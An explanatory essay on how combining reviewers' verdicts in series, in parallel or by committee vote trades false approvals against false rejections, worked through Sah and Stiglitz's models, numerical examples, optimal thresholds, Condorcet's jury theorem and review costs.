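# Serial and parallel review: the tradeoff between false approvals and false rejections

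## What a reviewer can get wrong

Many organisations have more than one person judge the same thing before they act on it. For example, two radiologists read the same scan, or a chain of managers signs off an investment. Any of these people can be wrong, so there needs to be a rule for combining their judgements into one decision, and that rule affects which mistakes the organisation makes. If every reviewer can block a proposal, the organisation approves fewer bad proposals but rejects more good ones. If a single approval is enough, it approves more of both.

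The standard model of this tradeoff comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986). They start from the observation that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They use "architecture" to mean the way an organisation arranges its decision makers: who gathers what information, and who passes what to whom. They mainly wanted to compare market economies with bureaucratic ones, but the arithmetic is the same if the *item* up for approval is a rocket launch, an insurance claim, a piece of code or the output of an AI system.

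An item is good if approving it would bring a net gain, and bad if approving it would bring a net loss. Approving a bad item is a *false approval*, and rejecting a good one is a *false rejection*. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) explains why even competent people should expect to make both errors. Time and effort are scarce, so a person extracts only part of the relevant information from the available data. Taking longer can help, but a late decision may be worth less. People also have biases that neither they nor their colleagues notice.

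All this assumes that the reviewers agree on what a good item is. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, distinguish their subject from the theory of voting, in which voters want different things. The reviewers in their model want the same thing and differ only in their judgement of whether an item will deliver it. Members of real committees differ in both their aims and their judgement. A manager who blocks a sound project to protect a departmental budget has not made an error in the model's sense, and better evidence would not change that manager's vote.

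### Moving the cut-off and improving the evidence

A test for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, can produce both errors. Doctors look for the disease by measuring fluid pressure in the eye. In the simplified version in *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000), a reading below 10 always means a healthy eye, a reading above 40 always means disease, and readings in between occur in both healthy and diseased eyes. If calling an eye healthy counts as approving it, a false approval sends a patient with glaucoma home untreated, and a false rejection puts a healthy person through needless worry and treatment.

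The clinic has to choose a *cut-off*, the reading at which it stops calling eyes healthy. A cut-off of 10 catches nearly every case of glaucoma but wrongly flags many healthy eyes. In the three psychologists' hypothetical population, a cut-off of 20 catches 90% of the diseased eyes and wrongly flags half of the healthy ones. A cut-off of 35 wrongly flags very few healthy eyes but passes more than half of the diseased ones. (The psychologists call 10 "lenient" and 35 "strict" because they describe the test as a search for disease. For a test that approves eyes as healthy, 10 is the strict setting.) Within the range where healthy and diseased readings overlap, the clinic can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other.

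More computing power does not eliminate the tradeoff between false approvals and false rejections. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, looked at algorithms that select airline passengers for extra screening. However accurate the algorithm is, the scores of dangerous and harmless passengers will overlap, so someone still has to set a threshold and accept the tradeoff.

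Better discrimination, meaning evidence that separates good items from bad ones more clearly, reduces both errors. If the clinic added a second measurement with information the pressure reading lacks, it could catch more glaucoma without alarming more healthy people. Swets and colleagues measure discrimination by plotting, for every possible cut-off, the share of diseased eyes caught against the share of healthy eyes flagged. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a test no better than a coin toss, 0.85 for the pressure test in their illustration and 1 for a perfect test. Changing the cut-off moves the clinic along its existing curve, while better evidence gives it a higher curve. In one case Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists used a checklist of features that specialists had drawn up, saw a computed probability of cancer, and became as accurate as specialists who used the checklist.

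*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), the working-paper version of the 1986 article, draws the same distinction in an economic model. Each reviewer observes a project's true value plus a random error, and approves the project if the observed figure exceeds a "reservation level". A reviewer who raises that level becomes "tighter" and approves fewer projects of every kind. A reviewer is "more discriminating" if the chance of approval rises more steeply with the true value. Adding a second reviewer can change both discrimination and tightness, because it brings in new evidence and the rule for combining the two verdicts makes the whole procedure tighter or slacker than a single reviewer. It is easy to credit the extra evidence with an improvement that came only from extra strictness, and to overlook the good projects rejected as a result of that strictness.

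### Series, parallel and committees

Combining verdicts is a problem because reviewers cannot pool everything they know. In the basic model, from Sah and Stiglitz's *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), each person may know a good deal about a project but tells the others only whether it looks good or bad. The organisation therefore has only yes and no verdicts to work with.

Under *serial review*, an item passes only if every reviewer approves it. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy, thinking of a company's layers of management, but the reviewers need not differ in rank. Sah mentions firms in which the technical, marketing and financial departments can each veto an innovation, and worries that this process may be too strict for unfamiliar ideas.

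Under *parallel review*, which the two economists call a polyarchy, an item passes if any one reviewer approves it. Photocopying reached the market this way. Sah recounts that when the technology became feasible, almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see an attractive market for it. Xerox did see one, and it did not need its competitors' consent to go ahead. The same freedom lets a single over-optimistic company launch a product that all the others had sensibly turned down.

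A *committee* can use rules between serial and parallel review. It has n members and an *approval threshold* k, and an item passes if at least k members approve it. The rule is the same as serial review when k = n and the same as parallel review when k = 1. A majority rule lies between the two.

"Parallel" refers to the reviewers' authority, but it is easily misread as a claim about timing. In the polyarchy of Sah and Stiglitz, a project goes to the second firm only if the first rejects it, so the two parallel reviews happen one after the other. Five people who read the same file on the same afternoon are in serial review if each of them can block it. The terms come from electrical circuits, where current must pass through every relay in a series but needs only one path through relays in parallel. Timing does affect the amount of work and the delay. A committee of five always carries out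 five reviews, while reviewers who work in turn can stop at the first rejection in serial review or the first approval in parallel review. But as long as the reviewers' habits stay the same, timing doesn't change which items pass.

People also state these rules sometimes in approvals and sometimes in vetoes, which can make one rule look like two. If a project goes ahead unless both of two reviewers veto it, then it needs only one approval, which is parallel review. Sah and Stiglitz say that an acceptance polyarchy is equivalent to a veto hierarchy, and the converse also holds. If either of two reviewers can veto a project, it needs both approvals, so it passes with probability p² when each reviewer independently approves it with probability p. In a committee of n members, requiring k approvals gives a veto to any n − k + 1 members. A five-member committee that requires four approvals therefore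 lets any two members block a project.

The equivalence between approval rules and veto rules leaves out the work of coordination. A firm in an acceptance polyarchy can go ahead without telling anyone, whereas a reviewer with a veto must make sure the others hear of the veto. The equivalence also assumes that everyone who receives an item gives a verdict. If busy reviewers don't reply, the item is blocked under a rule stated in approvals but goes through under a rule stated in vetoes, so the wording matters more in practice than in the algebra.

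The names "Type I error" and "Type II error" can also cause confusion because different fields use them differently. Sah and Stiglitz call a false rejection a Type I error and a false approval a Type II error. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page on factory inspection in the handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, uses the same numbering. Type I is the producer's risk of having an acceptable batch refused, and Type II is the consumer's risk of receiving a bad one. Drug regulation uses the opposite numbering. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, quotes guidance in which the US Food and Drug Administration equates Type I error with a false positive conclusion about a drug's effects. A regulator who relies on such a conclusion approves a drug that does not work. Both usages follow the statistical convention that a Type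 I error is the rejection of a true starting hypothesis, but that hypothesis is that the batch is fine in factory inspection and that the drug does nothing in a drug trial. The terms "false approval" and "false rejection" avoid the problem.

### Base rates and stakes

Two probabilities describe a reviewer in this model. The *approval rate* p1 is the chance that the reviewer approves a good item, and p2 is the chance that the reviewer approves a bad one. Any reviewer with some ability has p1 above p2. As a standing example, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, let p1 be 90% and p2 be 20%, and let 1,000 items come up for approval, of which 900 are good. On average a single reviewer then produces these results:

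| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Bad items | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All items | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

This reviewer is twice as likely to make a mistake on a bad item as on a good one, but makes 90 false rejections and 20 false approvals because there are nine times as many good items. More than half of the 170 rejections are mistakes, while only about one in forty approved items is bad. These results depend heavily on the *base rate*, the share of submitted items that are good, which is 90% here. If the same reviewer had 100 good items and 900 bad ones, there would be 10 false rejections and 180 false approvals, and two-thirds of the approved items would be bad.

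Counting errors is still not enough to judge the reviewer, since losing a good item may matter much less than letting a bad one through, or much more. Sah and Stiglitz combine the base rate and the consequences in a single number. Let a be the base rate, z1 the gain from approving a good item and z2 the loss from approving a bad one, and count a rejected item as zero. Then

β = (1 − a) z2 / (a z1)

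The numerator of β, the *stakes ratio*, is the expected loss from bad items if the organisation approved everything, and the denominator is the expected gain from good ones. Approving everything without review would produce a net gain if β is below 1, break even if it is 1, and produce a net loss if it is above 1. In the standing example, β is one-ninth of z2/z1, so it reaches 1 when a bad item does nine times as much harm as a good item does good.

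The stakes ratio also determines whether a single reviewer is worth having. Compared with approving all 1,000 items, the reviewer in the example gives up 90 gains to prevent 80 losses. If a gain and a loss are the same size, review is worse than blanket approval even when the reviewer works for free, because blanket approval nets 800 units and review nets 790. Review becomes worthwhile when β exceeds (1 − p1)/(1 − p2), which is 0.125 here and corresponds to a bad item that loses 1.125 times what a good one gains. Once β exceeds p1/p2, or 4.5, the 20 bad items that are approved lose more than the 810 good ones gain, and an organisation with only this one reviewer would do better to reject everything.

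Organisations do set thresholds badly. According to Swets and colleagues, the thresholds for HIV antibody tests came from blood banks, which needed to separate clean donations from tainted ones. Discarding a clean pint of blood does little harm, so a threshold that discarded many of them made sense. Testers then kept the same thresholds for diagnosing people, although a false alarm can seriously harm a healthy person. They also used the same thresholds for military recruits and visitors to methadone clinics, whose infection rates were very different. In aircraft inspection, the harm from a missed fault and the rarity of faults can favour different thresholds. A missed crack in a wing may kill everyone on board, which is a reason to ground a plane at the slightest sign of one, but cracks are so rare that this policy would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft.

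In practice, a and p1 are often hard to estimate because a bad project that goes ahead tends to fail visibly, while a good project that is rejected usually produces no outcome unless somebody else takes it up, as Xerox did with the photocopier. An organisation that learns only from its visible failures will tend to underestimate its false rejections, and may keep adding vetoes long after they begin to do more harm than good.

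## Reviewers in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz built their model because they were dissatisfied with how economists compared capitalism and socialism. The well-known Lange-Lerner-Taylor theorem held that a competitive market economy and a socialist economy that uses prices would behave essentially the same way. Sah and Stiglitz objected that the theorem rested on models that left out the most important differences between the two. In the usual models, a manager who needs a production technique looks up the right one in a book of blueprints, and nobody makes mistakes. If managers do make mistakes, it matters how many people judge an idea and whether one of them can go ahead when the others disagree.

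In a market, an inventor with a profitable idea can take it to a second firm if the first one turns it down. If a single government bureau makes all such decisions and rejects the idea, nobody uses it. But a market also gives unprofitable ideas more chances. Defenders of markets had stressed the extra chances for good projects. Critics of markets complained that nobody checks incompetent decisions and that several firms waste effort evaluating the same project. Sah and Stiglitz saw some truth in all these views and wanted to work out when each structure does better. They offered a model without data on actual economies, and they left out incentives and any link between economic and political freedom.

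Sah and Stiglitz argued that a hierarchy is equivalent to a market only if its central authority firmly commits not to intervene. They were replying to the objection that a hierarchy should never do worse than a market, because the authority can always imitate one by delegating its decisions. An authority with the right to intervene is also obliged to do so when circumstances call for it, and must collect the information needed to decide. Similarly, if a manager lets any of three engineers approve a change but routinely overrules their approvals, the engineers are in a chain with the manager at the end.

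### The approval probabilities

The original model has two reviewers. In the parallel version they are two firms, and in the chain they are a lower and a higher bureau. Suppose every reviewer approves a given item with the same probability p, and the reviewers' errors are independent.

An item gets through a chain of two with probability p × p, and through a chain of n with probability

pⁿ

For parallel review it is easier to start from rejection. The organisation rejects an item only if all n reviewers do, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the approval probability is

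1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With two reviewers, this equals p(2 − p). These formulas give the approval rate for good items when p = p1 and for bad items when p = p2.

The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, a study of COVID-19 testing, considers a strategy that gives a second test only to patients who test positive on the first. The chance of detecting a real infection is then the product of the two tests' detection rates, and the chance of a false alarm is the product of their false alarm rates. Because the tests can differ in accuracy, the product of two different probabilities replaces p².

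A chain always approves fewer good items and fewer bad items than the same reviewers would in parallel. To see why, Sah and Stiglitz imagine taking the second reviewer away from each structure, which leaves the same single reviewer in both. Putting the second reviewer back can only remove items from the approved pile in the chain, and can only add items to it in parallel. This is true of every item, so the result holds wherever anyone draws the line between good and bad.

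The two approval probabilities differ by 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that the reviewers disagree. If reviewers never made mistakes, they would never disagree, and their arrangement would not matter. Because they do make mistakes, neither structure can beat the other on both false approvals and false rejections, and choosing between them requires judging how harmful each error would be.

### Split verdicts

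With two reviewers, serial and parallel review both approve an item that gets two approvals and reject one that gets two rejections. They differ only when the reviewers disagree, in which case parallel review approves the item and serial review rejects it. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the items reviewers disagree on are, on average, worth approving.

Two reviewers split on a good item with probability 2p1(1 − p1), because either of them can be the one who rejects it. They split on a bad item with probability 2p2(1 − p2). With a as the base rate, z1 as the gain from a good item and z2 as the loss from a bad one, and with the 2s cancelled, parallel review does better when

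a z1 p1(1 − p1) > (1 − a) z2 p2(1 − p2)

On the left, a z1 is the expected gain from the good items and p1(1 − p1) reflects how often reviewers disagree about a good item. The right-hand side has the corresponding terms for bad items. In the running example, with 900 good items and 100 bad ones, reviewers who approve 90% of good items and 20% of bad ones split on 162 good items and 32 bad ones. Parallel review is therefore better if a bad item does less than 162/32, or about 5.06, times as much harm as a good item does good, and the chain is better if it does more.

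A lower base rate favours serial review. If the pool had 500 good items and 500 bad ones, the same reviewers would disagree on 90 good items and 160 bad ones, and parallel review would be better only if a bad item's harm were below 0.56 of a good item's gain. Greater harm from bad items also favours serial review, and doubling the harm from each bad item has the same effect as doubling the number of bad items for each good one. Parallel review is better when the stakes ratio β is below p1(1 − p1) / [p2(1 − p2)], which is 0.5625 for these reviewers at any base rate.

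Reviewers who become better at recognising good items can strengthen the case for a chain, even though the chain's main weakness is that it rejects good items. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one-half, so splits are most common on items that reviewers approve about half the time. If the reviewers in the example approved 99% of good items instead of 90%, they would split on only about 18 good items but still on 32 bad ones. A second veto would then reject very few additional good items, and the chain would be better unless bad items were fairly harmless.

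When β is 1, parallel review is better for strict reviewers, who are more likely to reject a good item than to approve a bad one, and the chain is better for lenient reviewers, for whom the reverse holds. Sah explains that if wrongful rejection is the more common problem, giving an item a second chance is more useful than adding a second hurdle. Sah and Stiglitz find something similar for projects of many different values. If these values are spread symmetrically around zero and the chance of approval rises linearly with value, parallel review is better when the average project has less than a 50% chance of approval.

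In the abstract of their 1984 working paper, Sah and Stiglitz say that the conditions favouring polyarchy (parallel review) appear more plausible. They also expect unprofitable ideas to outnumber profitable ones. Such a pool favours review in series if reviewers' standards are fixed, but it favours parallel review in one of their examples, where reviewers adjust their standards to the pool. Even with fixed standards, parallel review could be better if reviewers are strict. For example, reviewers who approve 40% of good projects and 5% of bad ones would do slightly better in parallel, even with five bad projects for every good one, if a good project gains as much as a bad one loses. Whether investors or officials are that strict is an empirical question.

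An organisation could also ask another reviewer when the first two disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, study a procedure in which a human and an AI system judge a case independently and a second human decides only if they disagree. The outcome is the same as a majority vote of the three.

### What each additional reviewer changes

The table extends the running example to three reviewers and shows how many of the 900 good items and 100 bad items the organisation approves on average.

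| Reviewers | Chain, good items | Chain, bad items | Parallel, good items | Parallel, bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 (90%) | 20 (20%) | 810 (90%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 729 (81%) | 4 (4%) | 891 (99%) | 36 (36%) |
| 3 | 656 (72.9%) | 0.8 (0.8%) | 899 (99.9%) | 49 (48.8%) |

Each reviewer added to the chain cuts false approvals by four-fifths, but the number of good items rejected for each bad one stopped rises quickly. The first reviewer rejects 90 good items and stops 80 bad ones, or about 1.1 good items for each bad one. The second rejects another 81 good items and stops 16 bad ones, about 5 for each. The third rejects 73 more good items and stops about 3 bad ones, roughly 23 for each, and a fourth would bring the figure to about 103.

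The later reviewers are as skilled as the first, but they do worse because they receive fewer bad items to catch and still plenty of good ones to reject by mistake. With each additional reviewer, the number of good items lost per bad item stopped grows by a factor of p1/p2, which is 4.5 here. This factor is larger for better reviewers because the first of them has already removed most of the bad items.

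If reviewing is free, a third veto is worthwhile only when a bad item does more than about 23 times as much harm as a good item does good. That could easily be true of a launch that might kill its crew, but it is a demanding condition for an ordinary investment.

Parallel review has diminishing returns too. A second reviewer adds 81 good items and 16 bad ones to those approved. A third adds 8 good items and 13 bad ones, because nearly all the good items have already passed and most of what remains is bad. The third reviewer therefore helps only if the harm from a bad item is less than about 0.63 times the benefit from a good one.

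Sah and Stiglitz show that when the pool of items is better, the best hierarchy has fewer levels and the best polyarchy has more units. With fewer bad items in the pool, another level of review would stop fewer of them, and giving rejected items another chance is less risky.

### Reviewing costs and delay

Reviewers take time and money, and the two structures spend them on different items. In a chain, the second reviewer sees an item only if the first approved it, the third only if the first two did, and so on. The expected number of reviews for an item is 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹, which adds up to

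(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

In parallel review, an item moves on only after a rejection, so 1 − p takes the place of p:

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

With three reviewers in the running example, a good item gets an average of 2.71 reviews in the chain and a bad item gets 1.24. In parallel, a good item gets 1.11 and a bad item gets 2.44. Since nine in ten items are good, the overall averages are about 2.56 reviews in the chain and 1.24 in parallel. A committee whose members all read every item would need 3 reviews per item.

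Sah and Stiglitz note that serial review (a hierarchy) needs more evaluations than parallel review (a polyarchy) if reviewers approve most items, both good and bad, and fewer if they reject most of both. The reviewers in the example approve most good items and reject most bad ones, so which structure needs fewer evaluations depends on the share of items that are good. Serial review needs fewer when that share is below about 43%. A funding body that receives mostly weak applications can therefore use serial review with few additional evaluations, because the first reviewer rejects most of the applications.

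The cost of reviews also determines whether to have a second reviewer at all. A single reviewer's approval probability, p, is exactly halfway between the chain's p² and the parallel structure's p(2 − p), so if reviews are free, a single reviewer can never do better than the better of the two-reviewer structures. But suppose each review costs one-twentieth of the gain from a good item. A second reviewer in the chain reads the 830 items that the first approved, which raises the harm from a bad item at which the chain becomes worthwhile from 5.06 to about 7.7 times the gain from a good one. A second reviewer in parallel reads only the 170 rejected items, which lowers the harm at which parallel review stops being worthwhile from 5.06 to about 4.5 times that gain. Between 4.5 and 7.7, the organisation does best with one reviewer.

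Delay is a separate concern because it affects the items the organisation goes on to use. Every item a chain approves must pass every reviewer, so if there are three reviews and each takes a week, the item waits three weeks. A good item approved in parallel waits about 1.1 weeks on average. A committee whose members all read at the same time needs only one week. Sah and Stiglitz rank the chain as the slowest of the three structures and the committee as the fastest, assuming that committee members don't spend extra time on discussion. They give patent races as an example of delay reducing a project's value, since a competitor may finish first.

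An organisation can get the strictness of a chain without the delay by having all its reviewers work at once and still requiring unanimity. In the example, this takes 3 reviews per item instead of 2.56. Working in sequence saves about 15% of the reviews but makes every approved item take three times as long, which seems worthwhile only if reviewers are very scarce. It saves much more when most items are bad.

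### What the formulas assume

The formulas require that reviewers' errors be independent, meaning that among good items alone, or among bad items alone, knowing one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. Across all items, two competent reviewers should still agree more often than chance, because both respond to the quality of the item. In the example, the second reviewer would approve 88% of the items that the first approved but only 57% of those that the first rejected.

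According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, researchers often assume that tests are independent because this simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another. The article gives an example in which the assumption fails. A PCR test detects the COVID-19 virus, while an antibody test detects the body's response, which can take weeks to develop. By then the infection may have cleared, and the PCR test is likely to be negative. A clinic that required both tests to be positive would miss more infections than the formula predicts.

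Reviewers often make the same mistakes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that errors in repeated judgements from the same language model were typically almost perfectly correlated. If all three reviewers in the example always made the same mistakes, the chain would approve 20% of bad items, as a single reviewer would, instead of 0.8%. Sah and Stiglitz also assume that a reviewer's decisions on different projects are independent. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that a lasting bias breaks this assumption by linking a reviewer's decisions on similar candidates, so the reviewer may repeatedly misjudge the same sort of applicant.

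The formulas also hold p1 and p2 fixed, which requires reviewers to keep the same cut-off whatever their position. But a reviewer who knows that two colleagues will check an item afterwards may well approve it more readily. Sah and Stiglitz warn readers to treat these comparisons with caution, because a change in the mix of projects will generally change how reviewers judge them.

Each reviewer judges an item only once, and the organisation's rejection of an item is final. This rules out the common tactic of resubmitting a rejected proposal. If an applicant can submit the same proposal to a single reviewer three times and gets an independent judgement each time, the approval rates are the same as for three reviewers in parallel, 99.9% for good proposals and 48.8% for bad ones.

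Because reviewers pass on only a yes or a no, a fatal flaw and a mild doubt count the same. Sah and Stiglitz defend this restriction as a simplified version of a real limit, since people can't pass on everything they have observed or fully explain the beliefs they started with. This defense is more convincing for a large bureaucracy than for two colleagues who can spend an hour discussing a file.

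Finally, the comparison assumes that both structures have the same pool of items and equally able reviewers, but over time the structure may change the pool. A project is less likely to get through a chain, so Sah and Stiglitz expect that a hierarchy would have to offer larger rewards for accepted projects to get the same effort from inventors. Sah adds that if an economy almost always rejects unfamiliar projects, researchers are unlikely to come up with many of them, however profitable they might be. A count of false rejections leaves out these missing projects because they were never submitted for review.

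## How large a committee should be and how many approvals it should require

Under a committee rule, an item passes if at least k of n reviewers approve it. Serial review (k = n) and parallel review (k = 1) are the two extremes. They are the only options with two reviewers, but with three an organisation can also require two approvals, which often works better than either extreme. Sah and Stiglitz worked out how to choose k and n in their 1988 article on committees.

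Suppose again that every reviewer approves an item with the same probability p and that the reviewers' errors are independent. The chance that exactly j of the n reviewers approve is C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. The item passes if j is k or more, so its approval probability is

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n

For two approvals out of three, this comes to 3p²(1 − p) + p³. In the running example, where reviewers approve 90% of good items and 20% of bad ones, the committee approves 97.2% of good items and 10.4% of bad ones. Out of 900 good items and 100 bad ones, it makes about 25 false rejections and 10 false approvals, while a single reviewer makes 90 and 20. The committee reduces both errors, which neither a chain nor parallel review can do.

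Requiring two approvals from three reviewers reduces both false approvals and false rejections only if each reviewer is right more than half the time on good projects and more than half the time on bad ones. The strict reviewers in the previous section each approve 40% of good projects and 5% of bad ones, so a committee of three would approve only 35% of good projects under this rule.

### The best threshold for a given committee

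To find the best threshold, consider what the organisation should do with an item that has exactly k approvals and n − k rejections. With a as the base rate, z1 as the gain from a good item and z2 as the loss from a bad one, approving such items pays if

a z1 p1ᵏ (1 − p1)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > (1 − a) z2 p2ᵏ (1 − p2)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Both sides would also contain C(n, k), which cancels. Dividing by a z1 and by the terms in p2 leaves the stakes ratio β on the right:

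(p1/p2)ᵏ × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p2))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > β

The left-hand side measures how strongly the votes indicate that the item is good. Each approval multiplies it by p1/p2, which is above 1, and each rejection multiplies it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p2), which is below 1. The best threshold is the smallest k that satisfies the inequality. If k = 0 satisfies the inequality, the organisation should approve everything without review, and if even k = n does not satisfy it, the organisation should reject everything.

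In the running example, an approval multiplies the odds that an item is good by 4.5 and a rejection divides them by 8. With three reviewers, the 1,000 items divide as follows.

| Approvals out of three | Good items | Bad items | Good items per bad item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656 | 0.8 | 820 |
| 2 | 219 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 1 | 24 | 38 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.02 |

Items with two approvals and one rejection include 22.8 good ones for every bad one, so they are worth approving unless a bad item does more than about 23 times as much harm as a good item does good. Above that ratio, requiring all three approvals is best. Below a ratio of about 0.63, one approval is enough. Between the two, requiring two of three is best. Adding a third veto to a chain also becomes worthwhile at a ratio of about 23, because it depends on the same question of whether to approve items with two approvals and one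 rejection.

Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, solved the inequality for the threshold. The best k is the following number, rounded up to a whole number:

K = [ln β − n ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p2))] / ln[p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1))]

For the reviewers in the example, K is 0.58n + (ln β)/3.58, so changing β moves the threshold by the same number of votes whatever the size of the committee. Multiplying β by 36 adds one approval, whether there are 3 reviewers or 101. In a committee of three, one more approval can turn a majority rule into a rule that gives every member a veto. In a committee of 101, raising the harm from a bad item from 1 to 100 times the gain from a good one only moves the best threshold from 58 approvals to 60. Disagreements about the voting rule of a large committee may therefore matter little, at least if its members' errors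 are independent.

### What raises or lowers the threshold

A committee should require more approvals when a larger share of the pool is bad, because an item with the same votes is then less likely to be good. If the pool had 500 good items and 500 bad ones, the odds that an item with two approvals and one rejection was good would be 2.5 to 1, compared with 22.8 to 1 in the original pool. Unanimity would then be the best rule for three reviewers if approving a bad item did more than 2.5 times as much harm as approving a good one did good.

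Sah and Stiglitz show that simple majority rule is best when β is 1 and reviewers are as likely to err on a good item as on a bad one. Under those conditions an approval and a rejection are equally strong evidence, so the committee should follow the majority. A lower threshold is best if β is below 1 and reviewers are strict, meaning that they are more likely to reject a good item than to approve a bad one. A higher threshold is best if β is above 1 and reviewers are lenient. When the two conditions favor different thresholds, as with lenient reviewers and a very good pool, the best threshold has to be calculated.

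The reviewers in the example are lenient, since they approve 20% of bad items and reject only 10% of good ones. A rejection from one of them is therefore more informative than an approval, and in a large committee about 58% of the reviewers must vote to approve an item to justify going ahead.

*Are qualified majority rules special?* gives a reason to require two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes even when all the members want the same thing, although such requirements often look like protection for a minority whose interests differ from everyone else's. The essay derives the best special majority from the members' ability, the size of the group and how far the group should favour the status quo before it votes. If most proposals for change are bad, a group with no conflicts of interest could still do well to require more than a simple majority.

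The best threshold rises as the committee grows, but by less than one approval for each new member. If the organisation added members and left the threshold alone, a bad item would have more chances to collect the approvals it needed. If it raised the threshold by one for every new member, a good item would need another approval each time without being allowed any more rejections. In Sah's exact formula, each new reviewer raises the best threshold, K, by an amount between p2, the probability that a reviewer approves a bad item, and p1, the probability that a reviewer approves a good one. In a very large committee, the shares of reviewers who approve bad and good items are close to p2 and p1, so the threshold, as a share of the committee, should lie between them. When reviewers are equally prone to both errors, the threshold should rise by one approval for every two new members.

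Better reviewers can justify either a higher or a lower threshold. Sah and Stiglitz find that if reviewers are equally prone to both errors, greater skill moves the best rule towards a simple majority. When the pool of items is poor, for instance, the best rule requires more than half the votes. As reviewers become more reliable, the required share falls towards half because the organisation has less reason to rely on its initial doubts about the items.

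Li and Hai tested this way of choosing the threshold on 174,384 approve-or-reject votes they collected from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact checking and code review. They estimated each model's approval rates from half of the items, used those rates to choose thresholds, and measured the losses on the other half for stakes ratios between 0.25 and 4. Thresholds chosen on the assumption of independent errors reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with always using a majority. Accounting for shared errors gave a smaller further improvement. Estimating p1 and p2 requires items whose true quality is known, and organisations seldom know the true quality of the projects they turned down.

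### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known result about committee size in 1785, long before the models of Sah and Stiglitz. It applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is right. If each member independently picks the right option with the same probability, and that probability is above one-half, a majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If members are right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%.

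The theorem follows from the law of large numbers. If each member is right 60% of the time, the share of members who are right in a big group will be close to 60%, which is a majority. By the same reasoning, a majority of 101 people who are each right only 40% of the time would be right about 2% of the time. That group would do far better to let one member, picked at random, decide.

Members need to be right more than half the time only because Condorcet's rule is a simple majority. Sah and Stiglitz point out that adding members can make a committee as accurate as desired if its threshold, as a share of the membership, lies between p2 and p1. A committee of 101 of the strict reviewers, who each approve 40% of good projects and 5% of bad ones, would approve only about 2% of good projects by simple majority. If it required only 19 approvals, it would be right about nearly every project, good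 or bad. So when a committee of cautious people rejects almost everything, the problem may be its threshold rather than its members.

Condorcet's other conditions are harder to relax. The most doubtful is that members err independently, since people who have the same training and read the same file tend to make the same mistakes. Members must also vote according to their own judgment, but a member who considers when their vote would be decisive may have reason to vote against it.

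The theorem also assumes that new members are as able as the existing ones. Karotkin and Paroush (2003), in *Optimum committee size*, studied committees whose competence falls as they grow, and described the choice of size as a dilemma between quality and quantity. A small drop in ability can cancel the benefit of adding members. A majority of three people who are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time, and so is a majority of five people who are each right 75% of the time. An organisation that has three good reviewers and can find only mediocre ones to join them should probably stop at three, or at least give the newcomers less weight.

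### What a larger committee costs

Reviewers also cost money, and each one added tends to achieve less than the one before. Suppose a bad item does nine times as much harm as a good item does good, so β is 1 in the running example. Suppose also that each review costs one-twentieth of the gain from a good item. The table gives the net value of reviewing 1,000 items when every member reads every item, in units of the gain from one good item. Perfect decisions would be worth 900 before review costs.

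| Reviewers | Best threshold | Value before review costs | Value after review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 630 | 580 |
| 2 | 2 | 693 | 593 |
| 3 | 2 | 781 | 631 |
| 4 | 3 | 828 | 628 |
| 5 | 3 | 840 | 590 |

A committee of three that requires two approvals is best here, though four members would do almost as well. If reviews cost twice as much, a single reviewer would be best, which means two fewer members but only one fewer required approval. Sah and Stiglitz show more generally that when members cost more, the committee should be smaller and require fewer approvals, and that its size should fall by more than the number of required approvals.

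These costs are also why Sah and Stiglitz do not expect to see organisations that never make mistakes. Engineers have long known from the Moore–Shannon theorem how to build a perfectly reliable network out of unreliable relays, by nesting committees of relays inside larger committees. Sah and Stiglitz observe that the perfect reliability comes from the unlimited supply of relays rather than the nesting, since one plain committee of unlimited size would be just as reliable. Sah doubts that an organisation would be perfect even if reviewers cost nothing, because people distort information when they pass it on and can mislead one another.

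#### Calling a third reviewer only on a split

An organisation can reach the same verdicts as a committee of three with fewer reviews by calling the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, since a third vote cannot change the majority when they agree. The hybrid confirmation tree that Berger and colleagues studied works this way.

In the running example, the first two reviewers disagree on 194 of the 1,000 items, so the organisation needs about 2.2 reviews per item instead of 3. With the costs in the table above, the net value rises from 631 to about 672, higher than for any committee listed there. The first two reviewers can work at the same time, so four items in five wait for only one round of review. The verdicts match those of a full committee only if the third reviewer judges the item independently, as the others did, which may be hard for someone who knows that two colleagues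 have just disagreed.

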